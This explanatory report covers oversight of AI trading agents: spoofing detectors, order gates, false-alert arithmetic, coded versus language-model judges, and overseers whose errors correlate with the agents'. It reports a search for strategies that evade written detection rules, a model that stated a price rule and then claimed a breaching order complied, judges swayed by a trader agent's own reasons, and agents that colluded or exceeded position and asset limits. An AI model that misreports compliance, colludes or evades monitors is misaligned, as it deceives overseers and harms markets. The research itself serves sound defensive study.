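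Nandi and colleagues also ran a scripted trader whose orders were small individually but large in total. The combined-total detector flagged it in all 40 sessions without a gate, and again in all 40 with the per-order gate. There were no alerts under the aggregate gate.

### Strategies chosen to avoid the rules

To find out what the written rules miss, Nandi and colleagues wrote a program that searched for trading strategies that profit from misleading orders without setting off an alert. They also asked Sonnet 5.5 to do the search, but it refused in all 240 rounds. They ran each of the 24 strategies the program selected in 100 new sessions, then compared the written rules with two other detectors: a threshold on the number of orders and cancellations per completed trade, and a statistical model trained to distinguish manipulative sessions from legitimate ones.

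| Detector | Selected strategies flagged | Large market maker flagged | Four other legitimate traders flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Written rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Orders per trade | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Trained detector | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Any of the three | 2,400 of 2,400 | 23 of 100 | 1 of 400 |

The written rules flagged none of the strategies the search produced because the search had rejected those that set them off. When the researchers drew strategies at random from the same family, the rules flagged 64 of 100. The zero shows that a determined search can evade the rules, but it doesn't measure how often they miss ordinary violations.

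The strategies also depended on a calm market. Nandi and colleagues took the ones found without a gate and replayed them on real Intel and Microsoft share prices. The written rules raised alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods. After a new search on the real prices, they raised alerts in 3 or 4 of 30.

The trained detector's perfect score has a similar weakness. The detector learned from 600 sessions of strategies from the same family as the ones it later caught, and it relied heavily on a feature they all shared. Nandi and colleagues don't claim that it would recognise other kinds of manipulation.

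Its false alerts all fell on one trader, so although the rate across the five legitimate traders was only 3 per cent, a firm that runs large market makers would face 15 per cent. The written rules raised no false alerts here, but that result depends on which legitimate traders the researchers included. In another test, the same rules flagged a legitimate market maker in 34 of 40 sessions because it replaced its orders so regularly.

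### What the gates prevented, and what they cost

The selected strategies set off no alerts under any gate, so alerts can't show which gate protects better against them. Nandi and colleagues instead measured how much each strategy gained by influencing prices. They ran each strategy twice on the same market path, once with other traders adjusting their prices to the visible orders and once without, and took the difference between the results as the gain. A gate prevents harm to the extent that it reduces this gain.

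In the market that responded most smoothly and strongly to visible orders, the average gain without a gate was 9.78 times the value of the smallest price step on one lot. A cap at twice the depth reduced it to 6.14, and a cap equal to the depth reduced it to 3.32. None of the three conditions produced an alert, although the strictest cap removed about two-thirds of the gain.

How much a cap prevents depends on how the market reacts. With a response fitted to one day of Microsoft trading in 2012, the cap at twice the depth reduced the gain only from 2.84 to 2.68. A longer search found a better strategy for the ungated market, and against that strategy the cap removed about 44 per cent of the gain. When only orders close to the best price could influence the market, the same cap removed none of the gain. The stricter cap removed roughly half or more in most of these comparisons.

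The measure doesn't identify manipulation. The selected strategies lost money overall in almost every setting, because they paid more in trading costs than they gained by moving prices. One legitimate market maker gained more from the same price movements than any selected strategy did, because it displayed large orders that it was willing to trade.

The stricter cap also hindered trading. The large market makers quote 12 lots at a time, so a cap of 10 lots almost excluded them. A trader buying 80 lots on a schedule completed 20 percentage points less of its order. The looser cap had little effect on smaller traders.

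A different rule caused most of the large market maker's lost volume. Both gates can suspend an account that cancels more than 90 per cent of its recent orders, and market makers cancel constantly. In 12-minute sessions, the aggregate gate with this rule reduced the maker's volume by 14 per cent. In hour-long sessions, the rule had time to suspend the maker repeatedly and the reduction was 75 per cent, so a firm that ran only the short test would have badly underestimated the effect.

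All of these figures come from one simulated account trading one asset. The language models came from one company, and the same researchers wrote the strategies, the detectors and the definitions of legitimate trading. The experiments are useful for comparing controls under identical conditions, but they don't predict error rates in a real market.

### When most alerts are false

A detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alerts if violations are rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 breaks a rule, and a detector catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate orders. In a million orders, there are 100 violations and 999,900 legitimate orders. The detector catches 95 of the violations and raises 9,999 false alerts, so only 0.94 per cent of its 10,094 alerts are real.

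The general formula is:

Share of alerts that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here, p is the share of orders that break the rule, d is the share of violations the detector catches, and f is the share of legitimate orders it flags. Improving d hardly raises the share of alerts that are correct, which would be only 0.99 per cent even if the detector caught all 100 violations. For half the alerts to be correct, f would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

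If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, finding the 95 violations takes more than 800 hours. If the firm instead used the same test to block orders automatically, it would have no alerts to review, but it would stop 9,999 legitimate orders along with the 95 violations.

A second check can help a great deal. If it keeps 95 per cent of the real alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones, about 90 violations and 100 false alerts remain, so nearly half of the alerts are now real. This assumes that the second check doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

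A false-alert rate of 1 per cent is optimistic for a language model that monitors other agents. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a language-model judge examined 72 recorded runs by AI agents, more than half of which contained a violation. It caught 52.6 per cent of the violations and flagged 38.2 per cent of the safe runs. Giving it more context raised these figures to 57.9 and 47.1 per cent. Without the extra context, about 60 per cent of its flags were correct, but only because violations were common in the test. At the same error rates, if one run in 10,000 contained a violation, about one flag in 7,300 would be correct.

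Newer models still have this problem. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on a different task, deciding whether an agent had done something its user should be told about. The models raised false alarms in 12 to 88 per cent of cases that needed no disclosure, depending on the model, the set of cases and the form of the input. Neither experiment involved trading.

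Banks have dealt with similar ratios for years. PwC surveyed 17 banks whose systems raised 11 million market-abuse alerts a year in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Informa Connect's *Market abuse and surveillance* (2019) reports that staff reviewed every alert and sent regulators about one report of suspicious trading for every 12,000. This ratio doesn't measure the systems' error rate, because a report doesn't prove a violation and an alert that staff didn't report may still have been justified. In 1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), 93 per cent of banks were confident that their surveillance could detect future market abuse. Their confidence doesn't show that it can, and 71 per cent of the firms named fragmented, inconsistent or poor data as the main obstacle to effective surveillance.

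### Silence from a broken detector

Data problems can also produce too few alerts. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes a firm that bought a system to detect insider dealing. The system raised an alert only when it found both a large price movement and a relevant news story, but nobody had switched on the news feed, so the firm had no insider-dealing alerts for more than three years. The firm discovered the fault only when the regulator asked about a suspicious trade it had not reported.

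A detector that raises no alerts might make someone curious, but a partial failure can be harder to notice. At a second firm, a coding error prevented the detector from raising an alert about a bond unless the firm had also traded that bond on the day its price moved. The detector therefore missed suspicious trades in bonds that were rarely traded. The firm believed the detector was working because it still raised plenty of good alerts about other bonds, some of which led to reports to the regulator.

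J.P. Morgan's monitoring had a larger gap. According to the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2024), the bank failed to feed billions of order messages from one exchange into its surveillance systems between 2014 and 2021. The bank checked some of its data every quarter, but not the feeds directly from exchanges, which it assumed were complete. It found the gap in 2021 while connecting to a new exchange, and agreed to a $200 million penalty.

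A firm can test for both kinds of failure. It can send a made-up violation through the detector to confirm that an alert appears, and it can compare the number of orders the exchange received with the number the detector examined. A firm that has run neither test can't tell whether its agents have behaved well or its detector has missed their trades.

### Good conduct by the agent or by its controls

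Gates, missing data and poorly chosen tests can all make an agent's record look better than its decisions were. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually detailed record that shows how hard it is to separate these causes. The researchers work for Hygentra AI, which sells agentic trading, and they studied four of the company's own agents.

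The data cover 2,627 positions that the agents closed between 12 February and 27 August 2026, mostly in cryptocurrencies. Of these, 2,144 were simulated at live market prices, and 483 involved real orders. Each agent had its own strategy and used a language model to choose the asset, the direction of the trade, a stop-loss (or "stop") and a profit target. A separate program, the engine, then opened and closed the position.

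Naja and colleagues applied nine tests. Five asked whether the agents followed their rules:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Do losses stay within the stop? | 97.5% of the total loss did |
| Do stops stay stable when markets become volatile? | Mostly; one agent's became tighter |
| Do stops widen after losses? | No |
| Do agents trade more often after losses? | No |
| Do agents hold at most five positions at once? | Yes, in 23 of 24 runs |

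The other four checked whether an agent's profits came from a few lucky assets, which matters for judging a strategy but doesn't measure conduct.

The result on losses is mainly evidence about the engine, because the model chose the stop but the engine closed the position when the price reached it. Most of the positions were simulated, so the result is also weak evidence of how far a real sale would have missed the intended price.

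From 13 to 25 August, the company switched off the engine's ability to close positions at their stops and targets while it moved its infrastructure. Stops were still recorded in the database, but the engine did not enforce them. 30 positions were eventually closed by other processes or through the exchange's records. This lapse improved the results. Without these trades, the summed returns of one agent, which traded breakouts from recent price ranges, fall from 9.9 percentage points to −4.7.

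The test for wider stops checks something the model did choose, but it can miss an agent that takes more risk after a loss. An agent that puts $1,000 into a trade with a 1 per cent stop risks about $10. If it loses and then puts $2,000 into the next trade with the same stop, it risks $20, yet it passes the test because the stop hasn't widened. Naja and colleagues could not check for this because about 89 per cent of the records don't include the position size.

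The test for more frequent trading is also nearly guaranteed to report zero. It compares the share of trades that follow a loss with the agent's overall share of losing trades. If an agent holds one position at a time and loses on six trades in ten, about six in ten of its trades will follow a loss, whether it waits a minute or a week before trading again. Hygentra's agents could hold several positions at once, so the test might catch one that opened extra positions after a loss, but it would usually miss one that only traded sooner. A better test would compare how long agents wait to trade after losses and after wins.

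The five-position limit produced the most informative result because an agent broke it. In one run, the agent that later had the best returns held as many as seven positions and stayed above the limit for 28 days. A working gate would have refused the sixth position. The limit was in the agent's instructions, and any other mechanism meant to enforce it failed in that run.

The limit also applied to each run separately. From May, every agent traded in two runs at once, so it could hold ten positions without breaching the limit in either. For 31 per cent of the positions opened in the second run, the agent already held one in the same asset and direction in the first. A single limit across both runs would have counted these positions together.

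None of the nine tests checked whether the agents traded only permitted assets. The company had declared a list of 12, but 165 of the positions, about 6 per cent, were in two cryptocurrencies that weren't on it. Naja and colleagues disclose this and show that removing those trades doesn't change their main results. They don't count the trades as breaches, though a list of permitted assets is one of the easiest limits to enforce with a gate.

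Naja and colleagues conclude that "the discipline held for all four agents". Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that the models, instructions and engine together usually kept losses near the planned level. That may be enough for a customer who uses the whole system, but not for someone who wants to connect the same model to another broker, where the engine and limits will be different, or who needs to know what would happen if the controls failed again.

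To separate out the agent's contribution, researchers would need to test the same agent in the same market with and without each control, as Nandi and colleagues did, and record every order it proposed. Hygentra's published data include only positions that the engine opened and later closed, so they can't show how often a control blocked a trade that an agent proposed.

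## Fixed code or a language model as the judge

A gate could have kept Hygentra's agents to their 12 permitted assets by comparing each order with the list. But a client may also tell a firm "to avoid speculative positions", and someone or something has to interpret that phrase before a program can check orders against it.

The judge is the part of a governance agent that produces the verdict. A coded judge, such as the one in GaaS, applies tests that people wrote in advance. A language-model judge takes the rule and the proposed order as text and generates a verdict. In a hybrid, a language model turns the written policy into code, and that code produces the verdict.

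### Three orders

If an account has a limit of $100,000 per order and a trading agent proposes to buy 2,500 shares at $50, a coded judge multiplies the two numbers, gets $125,000 and refuses the order. A language model would probably refuse it too, but it could get the arithmetic wrong, as GPT-5.4 did with its solana holding. The rule needs no interpretation, so the model offers no advantage. A hybrid works as well as ordinary code here, because a person can easily check that the model has translated the rule correctly.

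The agent then proposes to spend $20,000 on put options, which gain value when a company's shares fall. The client's written instructions, called the mandate, forbid speculative positions. The options work like insurance if the account owns the company's shares, but otherwise they are a bet that the price will fall.

A coded judge that checks only whether a trade uses options would either refuse both trades or allow both. A programmer could add a test for whether the account owns the shares, but only after thinking of this case. A language model can compare the order with the account and the purpose of the mandate, though it may judge the same order differently the next time. A hybrid can't decide anything until the model or a person defines "speculative", and writing that definition requires the difficult judgment.

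Finally, the agent tries to sell 1,000 shares while it has bids for 5,000 waiting just below the market price. This could be the start of the spoofing sequence described earlier. A coded judge can refuse the sale, but the same rule would also stop honest market makers. A language model could consider whether bad news explains the switch from buying to selling, if it receives the news and the earlier orders. A hybrid could apply a precise description of the sequence, but it would also stop honest market makers.

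### From a written policy to a check

AgentSpec, from 2025, is a language for writing rules that a program enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has three parts. The trigger is the event that starts the check, such as an agent's attempt to place an order. The condition is the test, such as whether the number of shares times the price exceeds $100,000. The enforcement is the response if the condition is true, such as stopping the order or asking a person.

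GuardAgent, from 2024, relies more on a language model. The model reads the policy and the other agent's proposed action, writes a plan for checking the action against the policy, and turns the plan into code. Running the code produces the verdict. For the put options, the plan might be to identify the company, count the account's shares in it, and allow the purchase only if the options cover no more shares than the account owns.

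ToolGuard, which Shi and colleagues compared with their control layer, is another hybrid. In *AllPath*, a paper about a trading agent with a practice account, Zhang (2026) treats AgentSpec and GuardAgent each as one layer of the oversight that such an agent needs.

If a language model writes the code for a check once, a person can read it, test it on past orders and prevent further changes. If the model writes a new check for every order, nobody has reviewed the code used to judge that order, and two identical orders might face different tests.

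A faulty translation can also run without errors. *Market-Bench* (Srivastava, Jung and Mateega, 2025) asked 12 language models to turn written trading strategies into programs that test them on past prices. It scored separately whether each program ran and whether its results matched those of a correct version. Policy code needs both tests. For example, a program that checks a 5 per cent cap against the holding before a purchase, instead of after it, would run without errors but let the account exceed the cap.

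Some phrases are much easier to translate into code than others. AllPath's code includes an example strategy for holding shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. It lists reasons to abandon the investment, including "significant market share loss" and data centre revenue growth below 15 per cent for two consecutive quarters. A program with the company's accounts could test the second almost as written, but to test the first, someone would have to choose a number for "significant". The strategy's coded stop-loss sells everything if the share price falls below $170, and doesn't test either reason.

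### The case for code

People who favour coded judges argue that code is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), works quickly, leaves a clear record and cannot be persuaded. Zhang makes the last point about deterministic gates. Zhang would use code to check whether an order exceeds a cap, since that is arithmetic, and leave a person to judge whether a stop-loss is too tight.

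Fixed code gives the same verdict on the same input, and language models do so less consistently. Xu, Zou and Xiong (2026) scored the trading simulations in their TraderBench benchmark on financial results alone because model judges introduce "uncontrolled variance". The simulations measured trading skill, but a firm has a similar problem if a model judge gives two identical orders different verdicts.

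Fixed code applies a faulty rule as consistently as a correct one. A fault in widely used software can affect many markets at once. WatersTechnology, a trade publication, reports that Nasdaq's Smarts surveillance software had a blind spot that affected alerts for hundreds of products.

Code that enforces a numerical limit cannot be persuaded, whereas a judge that reads text written by the agents it judges can be influenced by that text. Agents can still get around a coded rule, however. The search program in TradeGauntlet found strategies that stayed within the written rules, and an agent could persuade the people who set a threshold to raise it.

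An auditor can read a coded rule and rerun an old order through it to see which test the order failed, but can't tell from the code why a limit is $100,000 rather than $80,000.

Fixed code isn't neutral, because someone has to choose its thresholds. In TradeGauntlet, for example, Nandi and colleagues set the detector for spoofing-like patterns to ignore any order that was open for more than 180 seconds before the trader cancelled it. A legitimate market maker set off alerts in 39 of 40 sessions when it replaced its orders every 170 seconds, and in none when it replaced them every 190 seconds.

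The researchers first used a limit of 120 seconds. Raising it to 180 increased detections from 10 to 15 in a selected set of 15 cases, but they chose the new limit after looking at those cases. The program applies the same rule to all traders, but the choice of rule determines which honest traders it flags.

### Duties in open terms

Many legal duties use words that nobody can reduce to a number without interpreting them. For example, a firm may trade on non-public information if the information isn't material and no other restriction applies, but Skadden's *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (2026) notes that "reasonable minds can disagree on what is material".

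Whoever codes a rule may even have to choose between conflicting court rulings. Business Law Today's *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* describes two American appeals courts that reached opposite conclusions six years apart. One held that prosecutors only had to show that a trader knowingly possessed inside information, while the other required the SEC to show that the trader had used it. A program can enforce the first standard by blocking trades from any agent that has read a confidential document. The second standard is much harder to code because a program can't detect whether the information influenced a trade.

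A language model can work with a rule's original wording and with cases its developers didn't foresee. It still has to interpret words like "material" or "speculative", but it does so separately for each order. A firm that uses a model should record the model's interpretation with each verdict, so that a person can notice if the meaning changes between orders.

A firm can't find the right interpretation by checking which one makes more money. A client who asked to avoid speculation hasn't agreed to it just because prices rose. *Strat-LLM* (2026) had language models trade under strict, guided or free rules. Looser rules helped the models profit from a rising sample of Chinese shares, while strict rules protected them in a falling sample of American shares.

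### Models that trade under written rules

Researchers have begun to test how well language models apply financial rules. Pandey and Rajwal (2025) studied models' ethical judgment in cases of market abuse. RISCTrade, a benchmark by Huang, Li and colleagues (July 2026), tests whether models keep to a risk mandate while they trade. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as traders and as judges, using GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

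As a trader, each model started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten simulated days. Its instructions stated the rules it had to follow. The researchers based some rule sets loosely on those of the United States, mainland China and Hong Kong, and invented two others, one stricter and one looser. The model's objective was to earn good returns within the rules, make as much profit as possible, or profit without being detected. A fixed program checked every order and refused any that broke a rule or exceeded the account's funds.

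| Model | Average share of orders refused | Sessions with no orders | Average share refused when it placed orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | 22.8% |

DeepSeek has no average because too few of its sessions were complete. The first two columns are from Luo and colleagues, and the last is calculated from them. Astra's average is low partly because it placed no orders in some sessions, and those count as having no refusals. In the sessions where Astra did trade, the program refused a larger share of its orders than of Claude Fable's.

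A refusal doesn't always show that a model misunderstood a rule, because the models didn't always receive the exact leverage limit or the number of shares they had bought that day, which Chinese rules barred them from reselling until the next day. In a smaller comparison where the models had this information, the program still refused 7.8 per cent of Astra's orders and 12.3 per cent of Claude Fable's.

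The models also had instructions to trade conservatively or aggressively. The program refused 3.2 per cent of Astra's orders in the conservative role and 14.6 per cent in the aggressive one, although the rules were the same. For Kimi, the figures were 9.0 and 28.8 per cent. The simulated prices also differed between the two roles, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

An earlier test with DeepSeek V4 Pro showed that a model can state a rule correctly and still break it. Under the Chinese rules, a share could trade only within 10 per cent of its previous closing price. The model wrote that the price had risen by 15.4 per cent, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then submitted an order to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule. The fixed program rejected the order, but a reviewer who trusted the model's statement would have approved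 it.

### Models that look for manipulation

Luo and colleagues then gave the four models 900 records of simulated orders and asked whether each belonged to a manipulative pattern. The patterns included wash trading, spoofing, pump-and-dump schemes, repeated needless trading (churning) and trades timed to influence a closing price. For each record, the models could examine up to four records on either side of it.

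The researchers compared the models with a program of hand-written rules and with a classifier, a simple statistical program that had learned from 900 other labelled records. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of manipulative records flagged) into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
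| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | 76.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable | 75.1% | 75.3% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 70.9% |
| Hand-written rules | 79.7% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Trained classifier | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

Luo and colleagues calculated each measure for 45 groups of records and averaged the results, so the F1 scores don't exactly match those calculated from the average precision and recall.

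Half the records in every group were manipulative, so a judge that flagged everything would have a precision of 50 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 66.7 per cent. Two of the four models scored below that F1, and the best, Kimi, scored only about four points above it. Judging by its average precision and recall, Kimi flagged roughly six in ten of the innocent records. Claude Fable flagged about a quarter, so a firm with few reviewers would probably prefer it despite its slightly lower F1.

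The classifier had learned from examples made by the same process as the test, while the language models had received no examples, so its lead doesn't prove that code is better at recognising manipulation in general. A real firm may have few confirmed cases to learn from, and new schemes may differ from old ones. The hand-written rules, which weren't trained on examples, did about as well as the best language models.

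In another version of the test, the account names hinted at the owners' roles. Replacing them with neutral names lowered the models' F1 on the same trades by 8 to 18 percentage points. The models had relied partly on the names, which would be little help in a real market.

Luo and colleagues also rewrote and reordered the instructions without changing the evidence or the question. One version lowered Claude Fable's F1 by 8.1 points and another raised it by 1.9. Whoever writes a model's instructions therefore affects its verdicts, just as whoever picks a threshold affects a program's. Adding numerical summaries of the trades, like those the classifier used, didn't reliably help the models and lowered Claude Fable's score by 3.5 points.

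### Models that check another agent's order

The test closest to a governance agent's work used 256 orders that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed as a trader, half of which the fixed program had accepted and half refused. The four models judged whether each order was acceptable, first seeing only the rules, the account's state and the order. Luo and colleagues then added the trader's reasons and its claims about compliance. Two further versions also included either an instruction to check the order explicitly or the program's own verdict.

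The table gives the share of forbidden orders that each model wrongly accepted:

| Judge | Rules, account and order | With trader's reasons | With reasons and instruction to check | With reasons and program's verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

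Reading the trader's reasons raised Claude Fable's errors from 8 to 19 of the 128 forbidden orders. The instruction to check reduced them to 2. The changes for the other models were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment doesn't identify what in the trader's text misled Claude Fable, because the reasons and the compliance claims appeared together.

The models hardly ever refused a permitted order, so the instruction didn't work by making Claude Fable refuse everything. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still accepted about one in seven forbidden orders after being shown the program's refusal, so a firm can't assume that a language model will follow a correct verdict from another component.

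All the wrongly accepted orders either broke leverage limits or required cash or shares that the account didn't have. None broke the price limits or the ban on reselling shares the same day. The models therefore failed on calculations about the account, which code does best. The coded judge's error rate here is zero by definition, because Luo and colleagues used its verdicts as the correct answers when marking the models.

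These results support running the coded checks first and letting the language model only add restrictions. If code refuses the $125,000 order, the model can't approve it. If code allows the put options, the model can still block them or refer them to a person because they may breach the client's mandate. The model can stop a legitimate trade by mistake, but it can't release an order that breaks a hard limit.

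### How long a verdict can take

The survey *Agentic Trading* calls for fixed overrides that can stop a language model's mistaken orders "without introducing unacceptable execution delays". How much delay is acceptable depends on how fast the agent trades. A computer can compare an order with a cap in far less than a thousandth of a second. A language model must process the rule and the evidence, then generate an answer, which commonly takes a second or more, and much longer if it reasons at length.

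Suppose a model needs two seconds to judge an order. The agents in LiveMACE traded every four hours, so they could easily wait. The language models in TradeGauntlet made decisions once a minute, so a two-second check would fit, as long as code checks the order again afterwards, as it should after a human approval. If a market maker updates its prices several times a second, the order would be out of date before the model judged it, and only a coded gate would be practical.

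A firm could run many copies of the model at once. If ten orders arrive every second and each takes two seconds to judge, the firm needs 20 copies to keep up. This prevents a queue from growing, but every order still waits two seconds and counts toward any aggregate limit during that time. Cancellations shouldn't wait for a model. The gates in TradeGauntlet always allow them, because an agent that can't withdraw an outdated order may end up with an unwanted trade.

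A quick check is useful only if it runs often enough. AllPath's fixed program checks its trading rules every 15 to 60 minutes while the market is open, so a share could fall below its stop-loss price almost an hour before the program reacts. A language model that checked every minute would usually respond sooner, even though each check takes longer.

Firms that trade too fast for a model to approve each order can still use one to review orders afterwards. The European rule that requires alerts within five seconds leaves enough time for a model to give a short answer, but probably not a long chain of reasoning. A firm could have code raise the alert immediately and the model add an explanation later.

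## When the overseer makes the same mistakes as the agents it watches

Whether a language model judges orders before they trade or reviews them afterwards, the firm is relying on one AI system to catch the mistakes of others. The case for adding such an overseer rests on four premises:

1. The overseer receives the facts that make an action a violation.
2. It can usually judge those facts correctly.
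3. Its errors don't cluster on the cases that the agents get wrong.
4. The agents can't influence its verdicts.

If all four conditions hold, the overseer cuts violations to a fraction of their original number roughly equal to its miss rate. For example, if agents break a rule in 10 per cent of their orders and the overseer misses one violation in 20, 0.5 per cent of orders break the rule and get through.

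### Whether the overseer has the facts

An overseer can't detect a violation without seeing the evidence, which may be in an agent's messages or its trades. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a study of collusion by a trading agent, found that when a request to collude emphasised losses, agents agreed to it but didn't make the trades. When the request emphasised blame, they made the trades without explicitly agreeing. An overseer would have had to check both messages and trades to catch both cases.

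One remedy is to give the overseer both, which is usually possible when the agents belong to a single firm, but the extra material can also cause errors. In the *SafetyDrift* experiment, more context helped the judge catch slightly more violations, but the judge also flagged more of the safe runs.

### Whether it can judge them

Even good judges make a fair number of mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best of 30 combinations of judging method and model was right 90.9 per cent of the time about whether agents had completed tasks on a phone. The researchers also checked five methods for shared failures. At least four of the five misjudged some of the same cases, so switching methods would rarely have helped with those.

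*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a firm can't in general apply a judge's error rate from one agent to another, because the rate can depend on the records the judge reads. An overseer that misjudged 5 per cent of a cautious agent's orders might misjudge a much higher percentage of an aggressive agent's.

The firm can measure the rate again by having people check a random sample of the current agent's orders, including those the overseer approved. This takes a lot of work if violations are rare. If one approved order in 200 is a violation, a sample of 200 approved orders contains one on average, so a useful estimate requires checking thousands.

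### The arithmetic of shared errors

Even an accurate overseer adds little protection if it errs on the same orders as the agents. The share of cases on which both err is:

Both err = p × q + ρ × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

Here, p is the agents' error rate, q is the overseer's error rate, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent.

Suppose the agents break a rule in 10 per cent of their orders and the overseer misjudges 5 per cent of all orders. If these errors are independent, violations that get through make up 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent, of all orders. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises by 0.5 × √(0.09 × 0.0475), or about 3.3 percentage points, to about 3.8 per cent.

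For 1,000 orders, of which 100 break the rule, the results are:

| Correlation | Violations let through | Permitted orders refused |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 21 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 12 |
| 0.69 | 50 | 0 |

With these error rates, the correlation can't exceed 0.69, because at that point all 50 of the overseer's errors are missed violations.

The overseer is right on 95 per cent of orders in every row, so accuracy doesn't distinguish a good overseer from a poor one. A firm that judged overseers by complaints about wrongful refusals would prefer the one in the last row, which never refuses a permitted order but misses half the violations. The firm needs to know how often the overseer misses the agent's mistakes.

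### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

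These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't values of ρ. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, to people as well as models. But an overseer that reaches the same wrong answer as the agent will approve it, whatever the reason they agree.

Kim and colleagues used some models to mark the answers of others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given it too. They overrated models from their own developer the most.

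Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They measured similarity as:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A score of 0 therefore means that two models agree no more than they would by chance. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

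Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. When the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

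One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model got 51 per cent right and the smaller Qwen model got 41 per cent.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. If the pattern continues, replacing both the agents and the overseer with better models would reduce mistakes but make the overseer more likely to share the ones that remain.

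### Newer models, and a problem with the answer key

The models in those two studies are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better response in 400 pairs with reference answers. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

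A firm might hope that agreement among three such judges is strong evidence. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula to estimate how much independent evidence a group provides:

Effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three models are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from weaker open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

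Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the correlation of 0.56. If the reference answer for a pair is wrong, three judges that choose correctly will all appear wrong. Suppose 4 per cent of the reference answers were wrong, and each judge independently made a real mistake on 4 per cent of pairs. The judges would appear to be right about 92 per cent of the time, and their errors would appear correlated at about 0.46, although the real correlation was zero.

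Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 per cent of the reference answers hardly affected the estimate for the ten weaker judges, because those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs. Faulty answers matter much more for judges that rarely make mistakes.

These studies compared models that answered the same questions. In a trading system, one agent proposes an order and the overseer checks it against a rule, and none of the studies measured this. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore plausible, but it is not an estimate for any particular trading system. A firm can test its own system by running the overseer on past orders that people have already judged and counting how many violations it approves.

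### Several layers that fail together

Adding more safeguards has the same weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail on the same cases, all ten fail 10 per cent of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

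Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making AI systems safe with seven conditions that could defeat them, to find out which methods might fail together. The conditions included AI systems colluding and work being no easier to check than to do. The methods that fit most easily into current training, such as training one model on another's feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Methods that read or change a model's internal states had a different set of weaknesses.

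The comparison is based on argument rather than experiments and leaves out monitoring, but a firm can apply the same approach to its trading controls. Three seemingly separate layers, such as a position cap, a loss limit and a language-model overseer, can all approve the same forbidden order if they get the account's holdings from one data feed and that feed freezes.

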